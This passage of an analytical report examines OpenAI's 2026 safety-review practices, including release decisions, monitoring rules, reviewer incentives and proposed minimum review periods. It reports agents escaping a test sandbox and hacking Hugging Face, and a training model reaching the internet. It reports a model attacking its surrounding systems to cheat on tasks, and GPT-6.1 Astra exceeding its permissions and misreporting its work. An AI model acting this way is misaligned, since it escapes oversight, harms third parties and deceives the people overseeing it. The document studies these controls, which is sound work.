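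Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the break-in. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three then wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

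Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for saying little. The three researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. But even a justified dismissal can frighten the remaining staff if the company gives no written reasons, because they do not know which conduct to avoid. A cautious reviewer may tell outside assessors less and leave out things they need to know. A written finding from the board committee, with the secrets removed, would reduce this damage whichever side it favoured.

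### What happened to credit rating analysts

AI developers have too few reviewers with publicly known careers for anyone to measure how job prospects affect their work. Credit rating agencies provide better data because their analysts give borrowers and securities public grades for likelihood of repayment, and some analysts later join firms whose debts or products they graded.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who moved to firms they had rated. A generous rating proves nothing by itself, since the firm may really have become safer. So they compared the agency's ratings of each firm with another agency's ratings of the same firm, and looked at how the gap changed as the analyst's move approached. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. An invented case shows the logic:

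1. Well before the move, both agencies give the firm the same rating.
2. The firm's finances improve. The comparison agency raises its rating by one notch, the smallest step on the scale, but the analyst's agency raises its rating by two.
3. The improvement explains the notch that both agencies added. The extra notch is the possible favour to a future employer.

The study found that analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. It found no such inflation in their ratings of other firms. The ratings of future employers also became less informative when judged against market measures of credit quality.

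This pattern looks more like a career incentive than cognitive capture. An analyst who had absorbed the outlook of the companies she rated would probably have been too generous to many of them. But the study cannot completely rule out an innocent explanation, because an analyst may apply to a firm because she already thinks highly of it.

Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found a more encouraging result. She linked the careers of analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, to the securities they had rated, which were bundles of mortgages and other loans that investment banks assemble and sell. The analysts who later joined investment banks had on average been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Kempf argued that the chance of a bank job can encourage analysts to do good work, because good work shows their skill. The result may also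 partly reflect banks hiring the best analysts.

The two studies can both be right, even though their findings point in different directions. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia looked at how analysts treated the firm that was about to hire them, whereas Kempf compared the general accuracy of analysts who left with that of their colleagues. An analyst could rate most securities more accurately than her colleagues and still favour the firm that was about to hire her.

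An AI reviewer's career incentives depend on where she hopes to work next. If she wants to join the builders at her own company, every model she reviews comes from her prospective employer, as in the cases where Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found inflated ratings. If she hopes that a rival will hire her to run its safety tests, a reputation for catching faults should help her, which is closer to Kempf's result. Both comparisons are limited because rating analysts work outside the firms they rate and publish their judgements. An AI reviewer's findings may stay inside her company, which would make it harder for a rival to recognise and reward good work.

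### Whether reviewers should become builders

Movement between the two jobs has benefits beyond the technical skill that former builders bring to reviewing. Builders may take an objection more seriously from someone who has trained models herself. A reviewer who joins a product team can also use her safety knowledge to prevent faults, not just detect them. Candela, for instance, would have arrived at his healthcare team knowing what evidence the SAG expects.

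The costs are harder to see, since nobody knows how many odd results reviewers let pass because they wanted a transfer. A team whose head leaves every year also loses that person's knowledge of past disputes. But the benefits are large enough that banning transfers would probably do more harm than good. A ban would make reviewing a dead end for ambitious people and, if Kempf is right, remove one of the reasons to do it well.

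A developer could instead require a reviewer to stop reviewing a product team's models once she starts talking to that team about a job. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors already include cool-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and OpenAI could apply something similar to its own staff. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, when an analyst leaves a credit rating agency for a firm she rated in the previous year, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. An AI developer could likewise ask someone else to re-examine the last few reviews by anyone who joins a product team. This would take a few days' work each time, and reviewers would know about it in advance.

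### Domain teams or a separate unit

OpenAI's leaders defend the new structure as a way to involve safety staff sooner. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that they should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also argued for closer integration, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

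The argument deserves to be taken seriously. A biologist who learns during a model's training that it is becoming good at designing viruses may be able to change the training data. A separate unit that learns this a week before launch can only ask for a delay or for filters around the finished model. The skills also differ so much that a specialist in computer intrusions can contribute little to a biology laboratory trial. And a central unit can become a place where, as The Next Web put it, warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on".

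Critics reply that a safety team inside a research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. The specialists may work every day with people who want the model finished, and may depend on them for pay and promotion. Domain teams therefore improve competence but increase the risks from career incentives and cognitive capture.

They can also miss risks that belong to no single domain. The attack on Hugging Face involved hacking, but also agents that worked together and pursued a goal outside their test. A cyber team might have measured how well the agents could hack and assumed that someone else was checking whether they would stay within bounds. Jain's oversight of all the domains should help with this, if she has the time and staff to look for gaps rather than just collect three separate reports.

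In early August, days after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. This is some evidence against the gloomier view, since the company could evidently still act on a dangerous finding. But the assessment of those capabilities may have begun under the old structure, and OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

OpenAI could combine the two arrangements, much as the 2011 bank guidance allowed builders to do some validation work under independent review. Its specialists could stay in the domain teams and run most of the tests, while a small separate unit would have the right to choose some of the questions, repeat a sample of the work and look for risks that fall between domains. The unit's head would need to report to someone other than the executive in charge of research, and that person would also need a say in the specialists'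 pay and promotion.

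## Three OpenAI release decisions of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, but kept the strongest hacking features from most users. Later that month it withheld an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. A bank would call the first decision an alleged exception, the second a conditional approval and the third a refusal.

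OpenAI became visibly stricter over those eight months. Its reviewers may deserve the credit, but its agents had broken into another company in July, and that public embarrassment could have made executives more cautious even without the reviewers.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the High threshold, and said it chose the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out the capability. Sam Altman was less careful on X, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

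A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and GPT-5.3-Codex had several against misuse. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about another kind of safeguard, which protects against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards of this kind that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

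OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

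The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had listed long-range autonomy as a research category, an area where OpenAI was still working out what could go wrong and how to test for it. On OpenAI's own reading, a required safeguard therefore depended on a capability that the company couldn't yet measure properly. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

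OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It assumed the model had reached the dangerous level of hacking skill because it could not rule this out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model was not autonomous. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. One defence of the difference is that a company that assumed every capability it could not rule out would have to treat nearly every new model as dangerous in every way. That is a reason to set the standard of proof in advance, but OpenAI explained its reading only on the day of the release.

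The dispute has legal weight because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. Penalties can run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

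Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions and go beyond what the law requires. There are good reasons to separate legal duties from voluntary ones, but the separation may also make it easier to argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework does not break the law. After the July break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the safeguards.

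### Exceptions and weaker rivals

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI made an exception for GPT-5.3-Codex without the record, time limit and extra controls that a bank would need. OpenAI's position is that the rule never applied, so there was no exception. A company that can interpret its own rule when it releases a model will rarely need to request an exception.

OpenAI could easily have written an exception. In it, the company could have stated that the autonomy tests were inconclusive, limited how long the model could work unattended, and promised to revisit the decision once it had a better test.

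The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's framework formally allows weaker safeguards in one case, when a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not use this clause to defend GPT-5.3-Codex. An executive in a hurry can reinterpret a rule more easily than meet the clause's conditions on overall risk, public notice and staying more protective than the rival.

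The clause prevents developers from undercutting each other, but one careless company can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards are scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI and a second company both score 8, and a third releases a dangerous model with a score of 3. If both careful companies have the same clause, each may drop to 4. Neither may go below the careless company, but if both drop to 4, the public loses half the protection it had from them.

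The condition about overall risk should limit this. A hacker who can already use the careless company's model may gain little from a second one, but only if the two models are about equally capable. If OpenAI's model is much better at hacking, weaker safeguards would give the hacker new capabilities. The published conditions also lack an end date, so OpenAI does not have to restore its safeguards when the rival improves its own.

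### The Hugging Face breach and the training pauses

OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products for the test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

A review before public release could not have prevented the breach, because the harm occurred while OpenAI was still testing. This is why the bank rule on first use matters for AI too.

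Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the halted work case by case. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

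Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying the halted work would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there". Such a pause ends when the work meets a standard, so nobody gains by simply letting time pass.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule was stricter still. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surfaced worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule makes pausing the default when there is doubt, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex when its review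 left doubt about the model's autonomy. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

OpenAI later replayed records of the July breach through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had expanded the system after the breach and knew what the agents had done. A bank would want the system tested on events its makers had not studied.

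Such an event came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. The isolation had failed again, but this time the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November disclosures, says that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

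### GPT-6 Astra and its conditions

On the evening of 6 August, while the fallout from Hugging Face continued, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

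OpenAI published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

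OpenAI's reviewers then gathered better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on an established hacking test, but the reviewers worried that it might have seen the same problems in training. They built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched it find and combine previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated the model Critical. The reviewers did competent work, particularly in deciding to distrust a perfect score.

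OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. The table lists the main conditions that OpenAI placed on Astra before and after its release.

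| Condition | Deadline | Test for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Astra work stays paused if it falls short of the new security controls | None | The work meets the controls |
| The largest training run for future versions stays on hold | None announced; OpenAI restarted it on 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place |
| Staff get only restricted use of new Astra models as coding agents | An "initial period" | The model passes alignment tests that can block wider use |
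| Only selected testers get the advanced cyber features | None | None published |
| Monitors can pause or stop a user's task | None | None published |

Most of the conditions on internal work came with a test. For the advanced cyber features, OpenAI said only that it would expand access to people defending computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not say what evidence would justify the expansion, so an outsider couldn't tell a careful decision from a commercial one.

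Even so, the restrictions were much stronger than JPMorgan's 2012 action plan, which left the repairs for later. OpenAI had its restrictions in place on the day of the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that they would also block legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.

The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. At that rate, Astra would fail to refuse 85 of every 1,000 such requests, though separate filters might stop them. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July breach, in which a model faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

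Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A good reviewer would want decision-makers to read such reservations before a release. OpenAI's decision-makers may have done so, but the public saw these reservations only after the release.

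### Who approved GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used "we" throughout its account of the decision and named no individual as the owner of any condition in the table. Glaese, the safety head Saachi Jain and the researcher Fouad Matin explained parts of the decision to reporters, but that does not show that they set any of the conditions.

It also did not say who had approved the release. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate should have decided, on the SAG's advice and with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's launch-day safety overview mentions the SAG or the SSC. The SSC may well have cleared the release, since a first Critical model is the obvious case for its attention, but an unannounced clearance gives outsiders no evidence of influence.

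OpenAI stated, in the framework's terms, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the company followed its rules, the SAG had made a recommendation on that question. A published one-page summary of that recommendation would have shown whether the reviewers proposed the restrictions or accepted the product team's existing plan.

### Safety cases and a review at each stage

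On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out how the company wanted to review the training process itself. A safety case, long used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that it should have to produce this kind of documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that are hard to predict.

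The procedure looks more like effective challenge than anything OpenAI had published before. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, it has these steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's alignment, its isolation and the monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
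3. Senior leaders review the case. They include heads or vice-presidents of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case.

The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case in performance reviews, and the SSC can see the documents. The guidelines therefore cover incentives as well as influence. However, they reward the leader of the run for safety and do not mention the pay of the person who writes the dissent.

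The head of safety's veto improves on advice that the chief executive can ignore, but it covers training, not public release. The other veto-holders mostly lead research, so they have reasons to want a training run to continue, and the head of safety reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that take place before internal deployment and again before public release. The protections they cover change as a model advances. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how the model will behave. Once employees use the model for practical work, the company relies more on the model's own alignment. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, and it tests the isolation by having teams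 of its strongest models try to break out.

The review before internal deployment brings OpenAI close to the bank rule on first use. The company was vaguer about who carries out the review, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The Preparedness Framework still gives the SAG a role in releasing dangerous models, so the vague wording probably matters most at the earlier stages, where the July breach happened.

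### GPT-6.1 Astra and the refusal

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* cited other reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not always tell people what it had or had not done.

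Jain described a trade-off between laziness and overeagerness. If a user asks a model to update a file that it does not have permission to open, a lazy model gives up, and an overeager one finds a way around the restriction. A good one explains the problem and asks for access. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, which users would have liked, but too willing to exceed its permissions.

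OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users despite its testers' doubts. It later promised to treat deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch. This time it withheld the model, and the reported reasons included deception.

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been a postponement, and it may not have covered internal use. By November the company was saying it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its standards. ITPro reported that OpenAI would not say whether it planned to continue testing the model internally. Jain said the bar was extremely high for models that OpenAI ships to users, and that development inside the company should be safe too. But most of the year's known incidents had come from internal evaluations, and a model that exceeds its permissions can do more damage where employees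 have given it access to code and infrastructure.

OpenAI did not say who made the decision. The best evidence that reviewers had a part in it is Beaumont's report that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Jain's public explanation is consistent with this, but it does not show whether the head of safety made the decision, recommended it or only announced it.

### Reviewers, incidents and actual influence

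Under the bank supervisors' test of influence, the GPT-5.3-Codex release is at best a partial example of effective challenge. The High rating brought safeguards against misuse, and if reviewers argued for the precaution, they deserve credit. On the disputed safeguards, the SAG's judgement supported the release, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company would have listened to an objection.

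The GPT-6 Astra pause came within a day of a test result. The framework already called for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so asking for them took no special courage. Thresholds are supposed to work this way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* notes that this threshold had been theoretical until then.

The breach had happened only weeks earlier, though, and OpenAI gave different accounts of how much it mattered. In its August post, OpenAI named the breach and the Astra finding as the two developments behind its changes. It told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. Both statements could be true if the company had already been planning some of the measures. In its September post, OpenAI said it had begun the two-week training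 pause after the breach to strengthen its training systems. The test results better explain the limits on Astra's cyber features, since OpenAI would have needed some such restriction for a Critical model even if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

OpenAI's February decision is a rough comparison, because the company was working under the same framework without a recent breach. It had doubts about autonomy but decided to release. The framework requires more at Critical than at High, however, so the July breach cannot be the only reason OpenAI treated Astra more strictly.

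OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing instance. Staff found a fault, and the company withheld the model before any user had complained. OpenAI also gave up less than usual by refusing, since customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. The same fault had embarrassed OpenAI all summer. CBS News reported that the company had disclosed days earlier that its models had accessed two US government websites, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

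Public incidents and internal reviewers probably both contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. The researchers' finding gave OpenAI its only specific reason to do so, but without the incidents, its leaders might have decided that less laziness was worth some overreach. The supervisors asked only whether the review led to the change, so GPT-6.1 Astra would count even if the reviewers could not have persuaded OpenAI without the publicity. Influence that depends on public incidents may fade as people forget them, and the decision is too recent to show whether it will.

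A condition is more likely to outlast the scare that produced it if it has an owner, a deadline and a test for lifting it. The August monitoring rule comes closest, since it names teams, sets a 30-minute deadline and requires them to establish that an alarm was false. The pauses had tests and did not need deadlines, but no owner was publicly named. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was working on better measures of autonomy, but Nolan reported no commitment to reconsider the missing safeguards once those measures were ready. For GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain named the faults the model would have to overcome but did not say how often it could exceed its permissions and still pass, or who would judge.

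## Minimum review periods and frozen checkpoints

OpenAI promised in July 2024 to allow more time for testing, yet some testers had only days to test o3 the following April. A binding minimum review period would prevent the company from releasing a model until its reviewers had worked on it for a set number of days. The rule would achieve little if the company kept changing the model in the meantime, so it also needs a frozen checkpoint, a version that nobody may alter between its safety review and its release.

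No frontier developer appears to have published a rule like this for its own reviewers. A workable rule has to specify when the review period starts, what restarts it and who can shorten it, and some of its numbers will be arbitrary. But the case for a period longer than a week rests on fairly simple arithmetic.

### How much a clean week of testing proves

Some faults appear only once in hundreds or thousands of a model's attempts at a task. Reviewers who find no failures in the attempts they read can rule out only failure rates high enough that they would probably have seen a failure.

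1. Suppose the model fails in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. With any higher rate, a clean record would be less than 5 per cent likely.
3. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.
4. To bound the rate at 1 in 1,000, reviewers therefore need 3,000 clean runs.

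If a person takes 15 minutes to read a run, 3,000 runs take 750 hours. Ten reviewers each reading 40 hours a week would need nearly two weeks. In one week they could read only 1,600 runs, enough to bound the rate at about 0.19 per cent.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very reassuring for a popular product, since a million sessions a day could include 1,000 failures. Two weeks is also enough only if the reviewers find no failures. If they find one failure, they need about 4,750 runs with no second failure to reach the same bound, or nearly three weeks of reading.

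The calculation rests on assumptions that real reviews rarely meet in full. It assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 variations on ten tasks would reveal little about other tasks. It also assumes that the readers recognise every failure, and if they miss one in five, they need 3,750 runs instead of 3,000. Finally, it assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which is doubtful for models that can often recognise a test.

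Automated reading lets reviewers cover far more runs. Suppose another AI system reads 30,000 runs overnight and flags 300, and the ten reviewers need 75 hours to read those and find no real failures. If the system catches nine in ten failures of a certain kind, the reviewers can put an upper bound of about 1 in 9,000 on the rate of those failures.

For failures that the system never recognises, only the unflagged runs that people read are evidence, not all 30,000. The reviewers have 325 hours left that week, enough to read 1,300 runs. This gives a bound of about 0.23 per cent, slightly worse than if they had spent the whole week reading runs at random. Automation therefore helps greatly with familiar faults, but hardly at all with those the system hasn't been taught to spot.

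A good rule would guarantee both a minimum amount of review work and a minimum number of days. A company could reasonably object to a rule that guaranteed only days, because 20 reviewers would read the 3,000 runs in less than a week. But extra staff can't speed up everything. A laboratory trial with human participants takes days however many people supervise it, and reviewers who follow up a strange result usually have to see the outcome of one experiment before they can design the next.

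### Early checkpoints and the released version

The 3/n bound applies only to the version that produced the runs. If reviewers read 1,500 clean runs from an early checkpoint and 1,500 from the final one, they have bounded the final version's failure rate at 0.2 per cent, not the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 clean runs from the final version would give.

Training between two checkpoints can add abilities and change how the model uses the ones it already had. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Late training often concerns the behaviour reviewers want to measure, such as what the model refuses to do or how far it will go to finish a task.

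Developers usually respond by comparing the two checkpoints' test scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. Similar scores are decent evidence about abilities that show up in most runs but weak evidence about rare behaviour. If further training made a fault ten times as common, raising it from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fault would more likely than not be absent from a comparison of 500 runs from each version.

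Early checkpoints are still worth testing. Reviewers can use them to build and debug tests, and a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint is a strong reason to look for it in the final model. A finding of no dangerous ability is much less likely to hold for the final model.

### A 20-day clock

The best available starting point for the length is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most evaluations of the gravest risks. A rule built on that figure could work like this:

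1. It covers any model for which reviewers cannot rule out a capability threshold, and any later update to that model.
2. The clock starts when the reviewers have the finished model, a copy without safeguards, the training records and enough computing power. If the copy without safeguards arrives a week late, day 1 is a week later too.
3. The freeze covers the model's parameters, its standing instructions, its tools and the filters around it. The company records a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone edits them. Engineers compare the hash with the approved one before they switch the model on for users.
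4. Builders may go on improving a separate copy, but that copy needs its own review.
5. The period ends after 20 working days or when the reviewers have finished an agreed list of tests, whichever is later.

Not every change should send the reviewers back to the beginning.

| Change after the freeze | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|
| Further training, or compressing the model to make it cheaper to run | Restarts at 20 days; reviewers may cut this to 10 if the change only repairs a fault they found |
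| New tools, or more computing power for each task | Restarts for the affected tests, with at least 10 days |
| A weaker safeguard | Restarts for tests of misuse, with at least 10 days |
| New standing instructions | At least 5 more days |
| A stricter filter | Continues while reviewers check the filter |
| A repair to surrounding software that should not affect the model's answers | Continues while reviewers rerun a sample to confirm this |

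If every repair restarted the full review period, a reviewer might decide that a modest fault was not worth reporting because it would delay her colleagues by another month. The builders would also be tempted to leave the fault unrepaired. The shorter, ten-day restart for repairs is a compromise between avoiding these problems and allowing time for further review, since retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce others.

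The Code of Practice has a looser version of the same idea. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, additional tools and more computing power. But the company judges whether a change is big enough, which gives the builders more room to call a change immaterial than they would have with a fixed table.

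### Exceptions and urgent fixes

The chief executive should not be able to shorten the review period alone. A board committee could shorten it on a written request that includes the reviewers' opinion, lists the unfinished tests and states the limits on access that will apply until those tests are finished. The company would then disclose the exception in the system card. The "urgent business need" ground in the 2026 bank guidance would be far too broad here, because a developer could nearly always cite a competitor's upcoming launch.

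Security fixes need different treatment, because a fixed review period could leave the public using a version that the company knows is dangerous. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that makes a released model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The company can tighten a filter or switch off a feature at once, and neither step restarts the review period. If only retraining will solve the problem, the company should be allowed to replace the released version after perhaps a day of tests, then complete the full review while the repaired version is in use. It would keep the old version available in case the repaired one turned out to be worse.

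Builders could abuse this route by adding new features to an urgent repair, so an update released this way should contain only the repair. The route should also be closed to unreleased models because, although their faults may be serious, the company can wait for the full review before releasing them.

### Drug approvals close to a deadline

The best evidence that hurried reviews are worse comes from medicine. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines for deciding on new drugs in return for fees from drug companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They looked for later safety problems severe enough that the drug left the market or received the FDA's most serious warning.

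In the original study, published in March 2008, 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse approval. The FDA also found errors in the data.

Carpenter corrected the figures that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). He admitted leaving out four or five of the serious warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. The near-deadline drugs were still three times as likely to have problems, though with numbers this small, reclassifying a few drugs would change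 the ratio noticeably.

Deadlines may not be the whole cause. A drug with puzzling trial results may be riskier and also take longer to review, so it could end up close to the deadline even if no one rushed. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a longer sample and methods that compare similar drugs. They found the same link, and that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the last stage of deliberation, when officials settle a drug's warnings. But the evidence is observational, and a later survey of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the link as potential.

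Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might hurry even when it cares about safety. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An AI developer with an announced launch date is in much the same position.

Reviewers may rush even without formal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. In a research brief on the same work, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods would get a second review before the final go-ahead.

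Unlike an FDA deadline, a minimum review period forbids finishing early rather than late. But a company could turn it into a deadline by announcing a launch for day 21, so it should not set a public date or send out launch party invitations until the reviewers have finished. The holding tank would also help if reviewers approved a model on the last possible day, because a colleague could re-examine the doubtful results while the company limited access to a small group.

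Drug reviewers do have one advantage that AI reviewers often lack, which is that the molecule stays the same while they study it.

### Existing rules on time and access

The Code of Practice comes closest to setting a minimum period for a developer's own staff. Companies that sign it agree to give their evaluators time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. They also agree to provide enough computing power to repeat long runs and suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same. But the Code gives 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period, so a company can argue that its own tests need less.

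The company must report to the EU's AI Office on the access and resources it gave its evaluators, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office may ask for more. By the same arithmetic as before, five samples without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent. The samples can help officials understand what a test involved, but not how safe the model is.

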